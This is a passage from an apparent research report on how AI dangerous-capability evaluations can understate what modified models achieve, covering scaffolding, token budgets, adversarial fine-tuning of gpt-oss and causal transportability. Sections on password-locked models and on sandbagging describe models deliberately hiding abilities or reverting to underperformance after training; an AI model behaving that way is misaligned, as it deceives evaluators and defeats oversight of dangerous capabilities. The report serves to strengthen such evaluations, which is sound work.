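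An attacker with only one chance can't benefit from repetition or prompt refinement, but can allow a longer attempt, or practice on similar targets in advance and use the results to retrain the model or improve the scaffold. Such preparation took most or all of the eight hours. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend separate risk assessments for the two settings. In the server example, the evaluators gave the model a fresh copy of the server for every attempt, but an attacker on the internet might not get one.

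These experiments show that an improvement of more than 20 percentage points can cost very little. They started from a success rate of 58% on fairly easy puzzles, so they do not show that $36 would turn a complete failure into a success. Many real attackers could also do more than those in the study, such as adding web browsing or writing better instructions by hand.

### A common unit for improvements

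A gain of ten percentage points can mean very different things on different tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* proposes a common unit called *compute-equivalent gain*. It measures an improvement by the amount of extra computation in the original training that would have raised the score equally. Let S(C) be the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C, and S*(C) the score of the same model after the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is the number g for which

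S(gC) = S*(C)

If a model with a new tool matches an unaided model that had five times as much training computation, the tool's gain is 5.

Epoch AI, a research organization, surveyed improvements in tools, prompting, scaffolding, fine-tuning data and ways of choosing among several answers. The gains were typically between 5 and 30 on the relevant tests. Adapting the model to an improvement always cost less than 10% of the original training, and often less than 0.1%. Most improvements did not raise the cost of running the model, but some multiplied it by up to about 100.

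Evaluators can use this unit to compare a modification with progress they have already seen. If models trained with 30 times as much computation still fail a task, software that improves performance by an equivalent amount probably won't be enough either. If slightly larger models already succeed, a small improvement could overturn the negative finding. Epoch AI similarly recommends that policy include a *safety buffer*, which means restricting a model before it reaches a dangerous level if likely improvements would take it there.

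A gain measured on one test may not hold on another. The unit is also hard to apply to the most striking negative findings, where every available model scores zero. S(C) is then flat over the whole observed range, so nobody can say how much training would match a new tool that produces a few successes. A tool's value also seems to depend on the model. In the Naptime results, the same software helped GPT-4 Turbo far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

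### Larger token budgets

Most evaluations stop an attempt after a fixed number of tokens, commands or hours. These limits used to matter little in security tests, because models soon stopped acting coherently and a larger budget didn't help. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that this changed with models released around November 2025. When the institute allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, models solved about 8% of its tasks only after using more than 10 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, though older models gained less.

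An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, which many attackers can afford. At that price, evaluators who need 5,840 clean attempts would pay about $58,000 per task.

Models need more tokens for longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's, though individual tasks vary a good deal and better models may need fewer. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens. Failing such a task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens would be very weak evidence about the model's abilities.

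AISI also estimated the longest security tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million.

Gains outside security vary widely. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five other tests with much larger budgets than usual. The models could submit many answers, and an attempt counted as a success if any of them was correct. (HealthBench, a medical test, gives partial credit, so there the best answer counted.)

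| Test | Usual token budget | Extended budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

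The small gains at the bottom have different explanations. The usual budgets for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were already large, and the extension less than doubled them. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit. The HealthBench budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect, which is much better evidence that more tokens would not help, at least with this scaffold.

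The experiment also measured the value of a verifier by having the software tell the model, in half of the attempts, whether each submitted answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, being allowed to submit further answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Without feedback, most attempts ended when the model gave essentially the same answer several times in a row. McFadyen and colleagues note that such feedback is most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but may have no way to check an answer to a hard scientific question.

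Evaluators can spend a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt or on several shorter ones. Splitting the largest budget among ten attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget because they made better use of a long attempt.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, compared long attempts with repeated fresh ones on open-ended problems that give a score instead of a pass or fail. Suppose someone makes n independent attempts and keeps the best, and a rival does the same with m attempts. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best overall, so the first person wins with probability n/(n + m), and the odds are n to m. On the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings, this is an advantage of

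400 × log10(n/m)

Ten times as many attempts therefore add 400 points, whatever the problem. Liu and colleagues ran four agents for up to 100 million tokens and checked whether they improved faster than this. Several did at first, but all of them later fell below 400 points per tenfold increase, so starting afresh would have been a better use of the tokens than continuing. On one packing problem, three sessions scored 264 points higher than a single long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones. An evaluator who uses the whole budget on one very long attempt may therefore miss a success that a few separate attempts would find.

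Larger token budgets sometimes help little even when a model often runs out of tokens. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of security challenges, but a substantially larger budget improved its success rate only negligibly. A model that runs out of tokens may have been close to a solution, or it may have been making no progress. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench did rise with spending in its tests, but that defensive security work did not meaningfully improve.

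### Combining several models

An attacker doesn't have to rely on one model. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimated what 21 models could achieve on 16 tests if someone always knew the best model for each question. Choosing perfectly reduced the error rate by an average of 54% compared with the best single model on each test. With several attempts per question and a perfect judge that cost nothing, the reduction was 82%. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that chooses among models for its customers.

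The gains were smaller on long practical tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, always choosing the best model for each task raised the success rate from 40.8% to 49.0%. Software that has to choose a model in advance does much worse than this ideal. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested ten selection methods on 33 models and found that several recent ones, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

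An attacker who has a verifier does not need to choose a model in advance, because they can try every model and keep whatever works. But if another available model can do the task alone, the tested model adds nothing to the danger. For a decision about releasing one model, the relevant combinations are those that succeed only when they include it.

### Where to expect large gains

These studies suggest some ways to predict whether a frozen model will still fail with better software. Large gains are most likely if the first test left out a tool that a person would need for the task, as the original Meta tests did. They are also likely if the evaluators tried only one prompt or scaffold. Gains were much smaller from METR's improvements, which started from a model that its developer had already trained to act as an agent and a scaffold that worked reasonably well.

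The other two predictors, a verifier and a target that can be reset, concern the attacker's situation. A verifier makes repeated attempts valuable because it lets the attacker recognize a success, and one success is enough. A target that can be reset lets the attacker make those attempts and learn from each failure. Both also help software that improves prompts automatically, which can then test every revision.

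The server example does badly on most of these points. The model had no debugger, the evaluators tried only one scaffold, and a successful break-in is easy to recognize. If the attacker can also obtain a copy of the server, the 50 failures are weak evidence for the frozen-model reading. They would be stronger evidence if the evaluators had added the missing tools, tried several scaffolds, and raised the command limit until further increases made no difference.

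The evidence for these predictors comes mostly from security and programming, and none of the studies varied all four in one experiment. How much a model gains also depends on its strength. GPT-3.5 Turbo could make little use of Naptime, and older models gained little from token budgets that helped newer ones succeed. A scaffold that did not help one model may therefore be worth trying again on its successor.

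## Fine-tuning the model first and then testing it

Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can train it further, and tests of the original model may be a poor guide to what the new version can do. In METR's study of GPT-4, OpenAI's later training raised the success rate far more than METR's tools and scaffolds did. Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by training the model themselves before testing it. In the server example, they would fine-tune the model on security work, give it good tools, and run the 50 attempts with that version.

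Even if the strongest system that the evaluators build within modification budget B fails, another system in M(B) may succeed. But the evaluators now have to assume that nobody with the same budget will do much better than they did, instead of assuming that training adds little. They can support this new assumption by comparing their skill, data and computing power with those of likely modifiers.

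Developers who publish their models' weights have only recently begun to test in this way. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that for earlier releases, developers had reported how often the model refused unsafe requests, which describes only the released version. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to consider the whole range of versions that others may make, and calls worst-case tests after adversarial fine-tuning necessary before publishing weights.

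### Bringing out an ability and teaching a new one

Since test scores from before the training cannot show whether fine-tuning brought out an ability or taught it, Donoway and colleagues propose to measure how much information the model takes from the training examples. Suppose the model predicts the answer to each example before it trains on that example. If it gives the right answer a probability of p, the answer costs −log2(p) bits. A guess among four options costs 2 bits, and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. The *excess description length* (EDL) adds up, over all the training examples,

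(cost of the answer before training on it) − (average cost of a new answer for the finished model)

Two hypothetical models both start by guessing among four options, and both need only 0.2 bits per answer after 100 examples. The first reaches that level after one example, so its EDL is 1.8 bits. The second improves by the same small amount with every example, so its EDL is about 90 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first model needed much less information from the training examples.

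A single example can be enough if the model only has to identify which of its existing abilities the task requires. If only one of 1,024 candidate rules fits the example, that example removes 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule, even if the answer is one word. Teaching the model a new ability takes more examples because they have to cover everything the task requires. Donoway and colleagues compare this to collecting a full set of coupons. If a task draws on 100 separate concepts and each example illustrates one of them at random, the model needs about 519 examples on average to see them all.

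*Bits That Count* (2026) measured EDL across several model families and kinds of task, including arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and in many cases a few bits from one example were enough to reach a large part of the model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limited how many parameters could change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions in a typical model, recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it.

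A small fine-tuning test is therefore good at finding abilities that are already present. If a few hundred good examples produce no improvement, the model probably didn't have the ability in an easily accessible form. This is only weak evidence that the ability can't be taught, since a model that has learned only some of the concepts it needs may still fail most of the time. To rule out that the ability could be taught within a budget of B, evaluators have to spend close to B, and much of that may go to collecting the examples.

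The training method alone doesn't show whether training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. As Li and Liu explain, training on good enough demonstrations can teach a model behavior it would never have produced itself. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, may only make existing behavior more frequent. Evaluators can't use EDL to avoid training the model, because they can calculate it only from a completed training run, and it varies with the training algorithm.

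### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tests how reliably fine-tuning finds an ability that is present but hidden. Researchers know of few natural cases of hidden abilities, so the team created some. They trained a model to perform well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it did not. Then they tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. Because they could also run the model with the password, they knew how much performance there was to recover.

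Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information than a page of working.

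In most cases, training on demonstrations from one subject also restored performance in other subjects, even when Greenblatt and colleagues had locked each subject with a different password. Demonstrations from a subject they had never locked restored much less performance. An evaluator who trains only on harmless tasks may therefore miss an ability that the model hides only on dangerous ones.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own hidden ability, however many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

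Reinforcement learning with no good demonstrations, only a signal for correct answers, recovered most of the hidden performance in code writing and error explanation. It did badly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested more methods on models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover. Besides fine-tuning, it tested prompting and *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability but steering did not. On code writing, only fine-tuning worked on the more resistant models. The paper concludes that evaluators who can fine-tune should do so.

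These experiments give good reason to distrust a negative finding based on prompting alone. They are less informative about how often fine-tuning misses an ability in an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models specifically to perform the hidden behavior well, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, recovery took two to four times as much data. An ability might also be hidden by something more complicated than a missing password. The method also covers only abilities that some prompt could have revealed, so it doesn't estimate what a model could learn from new training.

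### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. It had confirmed that the default model stayed below its indicative thresholds for "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, High means a model gives novices enough help to create known biological threats.

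Wallace and colleagues then defined the modifier as someone with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialized data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars ("7 figures USD in GPU hours"), but who cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Wallace and colleagues acted as this modifier, using OpenAI's best training methods to produce one version for biology and another for cybersecurity.

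They compared the fine-tuned versions with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below High in both areas. In biology, they also compared them with three open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
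| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Professional security puzzles | Worse | Not tested |
| Five simulated networks, no hints | Both scored zero | Not tested |

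The biology training raised many scores, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The released version scored zero on the long answers because it refused, so the score didn't measure what it knew. The fine-tuned version exceeded the human expert baseline on the same task. It stayed below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had built training data for that weakness.

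The security training achieved little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Performance on professional puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Most failures came from poor general skills, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches. gpt-oss had already had extensive training to improve these skills. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts would be realistic mainly against targets that an attacker can copy or reset.

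Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already openly available but would not significantly advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### How well the conclusion holds up

The evidence for this conclusion is much better than a test of the default model would have been. Wallace and colleagues named the modification budget, put real effort into the modification, and kept the professional puzzles out of the training data. They also list ways they may have fallen short of the worst case. Their training set was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. To check whether restoring it would bring quick gains,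 they compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had about twice as much biology-related training data. The two scored about the same on biology, which suggests it might not.

The open-weight rivals received neither the fine-tuning nor the same scaffolds, which biases the comparison against OpenAI. Fine-tuning could only have raised the rivals' best performance, so comparing a modified gpt-oss with unmodified rivals exaggerates the danger gpt-oss adds. Wallace and colleagues therefore put most trust in the cases where a rival still did better. The comparison can understate the added danger only if they failed to get the best performance out of gpt-oss itself.

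Using o3 as a measure of safety is a more serious problem. METR (2025), which reviewed the methods before the release, notes that o3 had already exceeded expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so a great deal depended on the fourth, which tested finding errors in protocols. When METR asked for clear criteria for High capability, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had set them. Outsiders can therefore check that the fine-tuned model was mostly weaker than o3, but not whether being weaker than o3 makes it safe enough.

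OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR counts five of the six most urgent ones as fully implemented. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve the published account, and METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make in 14 business days.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the model for self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues write that the model was not close to High in this area and that further fine-tuning was unlikely to improve the relevant skills much. Here OpenAI inferred from the default model's results that modified versions would fail too, which is the inference the rest of the study was designed to avoid. The security results give this judgment some support, because general skills were also the obstacle there and training hardly helped. But that training used security puzzles, and nobody tried to improve the general skills directly.

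The comparison with other models is also out of date. AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that an open-weight model released that autumn matched Anthropic's leading public model of June 2026 on three new simulated networks. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on offensive security tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Since attackers now have much stronger open-weight models, gpt-oss adds less to the danger than it did in 2025. But a new model that adds nothing to what is openly available today could be far more dangerous than gpt-oss was. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem, warning that a series of releases could reach High capability through small steps, none of which looks important by itself.

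### Worst-case tests in 2026

The kind of testing done in the gpt-oss study has not become standard practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies no leading open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release, and notes that evaluators have few ready-made tools for such tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires malicious fine-tuning, but that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

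AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) applies this method to protein models whose developers had kept some dangerous material out of the training data. Some developers had cited such filtering as a reason the weights were safe to publish. AISI found that filtering reduced the targeted abilities and largely spared others, but that the reduction did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A filtered model may really lack an ability, and the safety of publishing it then depends on how hard that ability is to teach. AISI notes that reversing data filtering often takes much more computing power than reversing safeguards added after the main training.

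Evaluators of closed models can do part of this work without fine-tuning. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI provided several versions of one model, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. This let SecureBio measure the model's knowledge of biology separately from its refusals. A test like this prevents evaluators from mistaking a refusal for inability, but it doesn't show what the model would do after training on biology.

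### When a test team can stand in for outsiders

In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI's researchers stood in for everyone who might modify the model. Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research, explains when this works. A test team puts an upper limit on what outsiders will achieve if it is at least as capable as they are, which mostly depends on their relative labor and skill. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each contractor is likely to be more skilled.

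By this standard, OpenAI had a strong case that criminals with less money and no comparable training methods would do no better at fine-tuning the model. Its case was weaker for a government laboratory with its own specialists and data. The argument also works better for computing power than for data, since a small organization may hold unusual records that OpenAI couldn't buy.

The comparison is valid only while the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Training methods and scaffolds improve, so a million dollars will buy a larger set of modified systems next year than it does now, and M(B) grows even if B stays the same. Clymer doubts that a developer could assemble a team that could stand in for the whole machine learning research community. But if the team represents amateur attackers, it doesn't have to be better than that community, because it can read the same published research as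 the attackers and repeat its tests.

Repeated tests are useful only if the developer can act on the results. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model when a new training method makes it dangerous, but nobody can recall published weights. The first test of an open-weight model therefore has to account for methods that do not exist yet, either by forecasting them or by leaving a margin for improvement.

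### Why fine-tuning can still understate an ability

Even a very capable team may fail to bring out a model's full abilities. One reason is poor demonstrations. People can demonstrate only what they can do, and a model may do better with strategies no person would use. Clymer gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. A model trained to imitate the humans might lose that advantage. Good demonstrations are also expensive, so a team may have too few of them. The experiments with Llama 7B support the concern about quality, since adding more examples from a weak source did not make up for the examples' low quality.

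Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, but it depends on the training signal. If the graders cannot tell an excellent attempt from a fairly good one, training does not push the model toward the excellent one and may teach it to exploit the graders' mistakes. This is a small problem for a break-in on the server, which is easy to grade, but a larger one for a plan for a biological experiment, which somebody would have to test in a laboratory. Training also cannot reward a good strategy until the model comes up with it, as the failed attempts to recover mathematical ability illustrate.

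Fine-tuning may also fail to reveal an ability because the training tasks differ from the test tasks. This matters most if the model is *sandbagging*, or underperforming on purpose. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the others. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is in the test set, training will not have discouraged it from holding back. A model might also recognize that it did not write the demonstrations, imitate them during training, and then go back to underperforming when it writes its own answers. Clymer is fairly optimistic about simpler cases. Learning not to hold back is a small change, so a few examples may be enough if the model also holds back during training.

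On the budget reading, these weaknesses matter only if outsiders don't share them. If nobody can write a good demonstration of some task, attackers can't train on one either, although a model acting on its own might still have the ability. The danger comes from people who modify the model using better material than the evaluators had, even if they mean no harm. METR mentions a biology start-up that extensively retrains gpt-oss for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI's definition of the threat excluded that case.

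## Formal conditions for carrying a result to another system

OpenAI found out what a fine-tuned gpt-oss could do by building and testing it. Nobody can build every system in M(B), so evaluators would like to calculate the success rates of some modified systems from tests of the original. Statisticians have worked out when such a calculation is valid, mostly with medical trials in mind. They call a causal result *transportable* if they can compute it for a new setting, the target, from experiments in the original setting and limited data from the target.

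### Graphs, interventions and differences

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) starts with an imaginary trial of a treatment in Los Angeles. Doctors in New York want to know how well the treatment would work there, but New Yorkers in the example are older on average, and age affects the outcome.

A *causal graph* represents each variable as a node, with an arrow from one node to another if the first variable directly affects the second. Here X is the treatment, Y the outcome and Z the patient's age. Arrows run from X and Z to Y, and another runs from Z to X because older people seek treatment more often. A missing arrow represents the assumption that one variable has no direct effect on the other.

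Because of the arrow from age to treatment, comparing people who chose the treatment with people who did not would mix up the effects of treatment and age. In a randomized trial, the researchers decide who gets the treatment. Pearl writes do(x) for this kind of *intervention*, which sets X to the value x and leaves everything else as it was. In the graph, the intervention deletes every arrow into X. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of outcome y when someone sets X to x, whereas P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where X happened to be x.

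The two can differ for AI systems too. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that sends harder questions to a larger model. The larger model may look worse in the service's records only because its questions were harder. Evaluators who choose which system to run on which task avoid this problem.

To compare two settings, Pearl and Bareinboim add nodes labeled S to the graph, producing a *selection diagram*. An S node points at each variable whose causes may work differently in the target. If Los Angeles and New York differ only in the ages of their residents, the diagram has a single S node, pointing at Z. Leaving out an arrow from S to Y means assuming that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities.

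### The transport formula

Researchers can adjust for the difference between the cities if the measured variables Z separate S from Y. Z does this if, after the arrows into X are deleted, no path from S to Y is open once X and Z are known. A path is any chain of arrows, whichever way the arrows point. Knowing the middle variable in a chain such as S → Z → Y closes the path. If Z is a patient's age, for example, the city gives no further information about the outcome once we know the age.

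The rule reverses where two arrows meet. In A → C ← B, the path is closed until we learn C, or something that C affects. Two coin tosses are independent, for example, but if we hear that at least one came up tails and then learn that the first was heads, we know the second was tails.

If Z passes this test and the treatment does not affect it, the effect in the target is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), summed over all values of z

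where the asterisk marks the target. The first factor is the probability of the outcome at each value of z, which comes from the original experiment. The second is how common each value is in the target, which researchers can learn without giving anyone the treatment. For New York, they take the results for each age group in Los Angeles and weight them by the ages of New Yorkers.

The experiment must have included every value of z that occurs in the target. *Variable selection for transportability* (Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues, 2019) calls this requirement transport-positivity. If a trial enrolled nobody over 80, it has no result to weight for that group.

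Sometimes the treatment affects Z, as when a drug acts partly by changing a patient's cholesterol. The weights must then be P*(z | do(x)), the frequencies of Z that would result from treating people in the target population.

It also matters why Z is associated with the outcome. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers never recorded age, but they know that the cities differ in language skills, which depend on age and don't affect the outcome. The Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment if New Yorkers learn languages earlier and the ages are the same, but not if the ages differ. The researchers' data could be identical in both cases, so they can choose the right calculation only by knowing the causes.

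More complicated diagrams may require several such steps. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, proved that their procedure for finding these steps is complete, meaning that it returns a formula whenever the diagram allows the effect in the target to be calculated exactly from experiments in the original setting and observations in both settings. If it returns no formula, two worlds could fit the diagram and all the data but have different effects in the target, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

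The proof assumes the diagram is correct, and it concerns exact values. But an upper limit is often enough for a safety argument. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) defines an effect as partially transportable if the diagram and data confine it to a range narrower than 0 to 1.

Medical researchers have used these methods less than the theory might suggest. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* (Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues, 2025) found 64 studies that carried an estimated effect to another population. Only 20 aimed to answer a practical question, and the rest mainly developed methods. In nine of the 20, the researchers had full treatment and outcome data for the target population, which makes it possible to check a prediction. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues,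 2026), a framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, tells researchers to check whether the assumptions are plausible before they calculate anything, and calls for more empirical testing of the methods.

### From 3% to 24% with a search tool

Using this theory to predict whether a modified AI model will succeed where the original failed is largely this report's own idea. The closest published work addresses other problems. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose using transportability to predict which prompts an edit to a model's internals will work on, but pose this as an open question. Frauen and colleagues treat changes to an AI system as interventions, and likewise list the effects of changing its tools as a research topic.

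Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) apply the same ideas to scoring in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*. Many evaluations use a language model to judge whether an agent succeeded. The paper cites an analysis in which three such judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Evaluators who measure a judge's error rate on one agent may therefore misjudge another that works for longer. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same average error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 runs. This matters for negative findings because a modified system with a larger token budget may succeed more often in long attempts, where such a judge would miss most of the successes.

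To apply the transport formula to the server, suppose it has a ten-page manual and one page describes the faulty component. The scaffold begins each attempt by copying one randomly chosen page into the prompt. The model breaks into the server in 30% of attempts with the right page and in none with any other page. Later, a user replaces the random choice with a search tool that finds the right page in 80% of attempts.

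| Page in the prompt | Success rate with this page | Share of attempts in the test | Share of attempts with the search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 30% | 10% | 80% |
| Any other | 0% | 90% | 20% |
| **Overall success rate** | | **3%** | **24%** |

In the test, the success rate is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, so the probability that all 50 attempts fail is 0.97^50, or about 22%.

Here X is running the model on the task, Z is whether the prompt contains the right page, and Y is a break-in. The search tool changes only how a page gets into the prompt, so the diagram has one S node, which points at Z. Knowing Z closes the path S → Z → Y, and the formula gives

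0.3 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 24%

The model is no better at using the page than before. It just has the right page eight times as often.

After 50 failures, the evaluators would not know the 30% figure. About five of their attempts would have included the right page, and five straight failures are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 45% when that page is included. At 45%, the search tool would raise the overall success rate to at least 36%. The 5.8% limit would still be correct for the tested system, but it would apply to a mix of prompts that the user no longer uses.

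The evaluators could have found the problem by putting the right page into the prompt themselves. Ten attempts with the page would all fail 2.8% of the time (0.7^10), so they would expose the ability 97% of the time, compared with 78% for the 50 ordinary attempts.

Evaluators have to find out what the model was missing to know which page to supply. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that if every agent fails at the same obstacle, such as a pop-up window on a website, evaluators can use the records to infer something about how agents would do without it. Records are less informative when successes are rare. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, agents that wrote tests for their own code did better at intermediate stages, but so few agents finished that the records showed no link between writing tests and final success.

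The evaluators can also test the two steps separately. They can measure how often the search tool finds the right page, which doesn't require attacking a server, and what the model does with the page, which doesn't require the tool. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives a general example in which two sources each supply part of the calculation, and neither has to reproduce the whole target.

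### Supplying the information and waiting for it to turn up

The scaffold chose pages at random, so attempts with the right page differed from the others only in that page. The calculation would be less reliable if the model had found the page itself.

Imagine a test on many different servers. One in ten has a careless administrator, who leaves the manual where the model can read it and also chooses weak passwords. On these servers, the model breaks in 30% of the time. On the others it never sees the manual and never succeeds, and even with the right page it would succeed only 5% of the time. The evaluators' records would again show a 30% success rate with the page and none without it. If a search tool raised the share of attempts with the page to 80%, by adding it on well-kept servers, the formula would again predict 24%. The true rate would be

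0.1 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 6.5%

This happens because two arrows now point to Z, one from the search tool and one from the administrator's carelessness. Among attempts with the page, those without a search tool are more likely to involve a careless administrator. This opens a path from S to Y, so Z no longer separates them. If the evaluators had supplied the page on every server, they would have measured a success rate of 7.5%, close to the true figure. If the model had instead found the page mainly on the hardest servers, the search tool would have looked less useful in the records than it is.

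Evaluators can make a similar mistake with measures of effort. Suppose attempts with more than 150 commands often make good progress because the model keeps going when it has found a promising lead. A scaffold that forces the model to issue more commands will not give it a lead. The number of commands here corresponds to language skills in Pearl and Bareinboim's example.

Many search tools run only when the model calls them. The treatment then affects Z, so the evaluators need P*(z | do(x)), which is how often the modified system gets the page when it runs on the task. The tool's hit rate on well-written queries would overestimate this frequency if the model writes poor queries or never searches.

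### Fine-tuning changes the success rates themselves

The formula reuses the success rate in each condition, P(y | do(x), z), and fine-tuning can change that rate. Suppose the user also fine-tunes the model on accounts of similar break-ins. Its success rate rises from 30% to 70% with the right page and from zero to 20% without it. With the search tool, the system now succeeds in 60% of attempts, but the formula with the old rates still gives 24%. In the diagram, an S node should point at Y, and conditioning on which page was in the prompt does not block that path.

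*DCAS* (2026), a study of programming agents, found that fine-tuned models' scores varied much more between scaffolds (the software surrounding the model) than the scores of the models they came from. Every fine-tuned model also got worse on at least one scaffold it had not trained with. Training had changed how success depended on the scaffold, so the original model's results under each scaffold would have been a poor guide to the fine-tuned model's results.

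Some fine-tuning may come closer to changing only Z, if Z is whether the model attempts the task or refuses it. Training that only removes refusals makes attempts more common, and the success rate among earlier attempts might then carry over. It would not carry over if the model had mainly refused the easier tasks, or if training also improved its skills. The biology training of gpt-oss removed refusals and raised ability, so its diagram needs S nodes for both changes.

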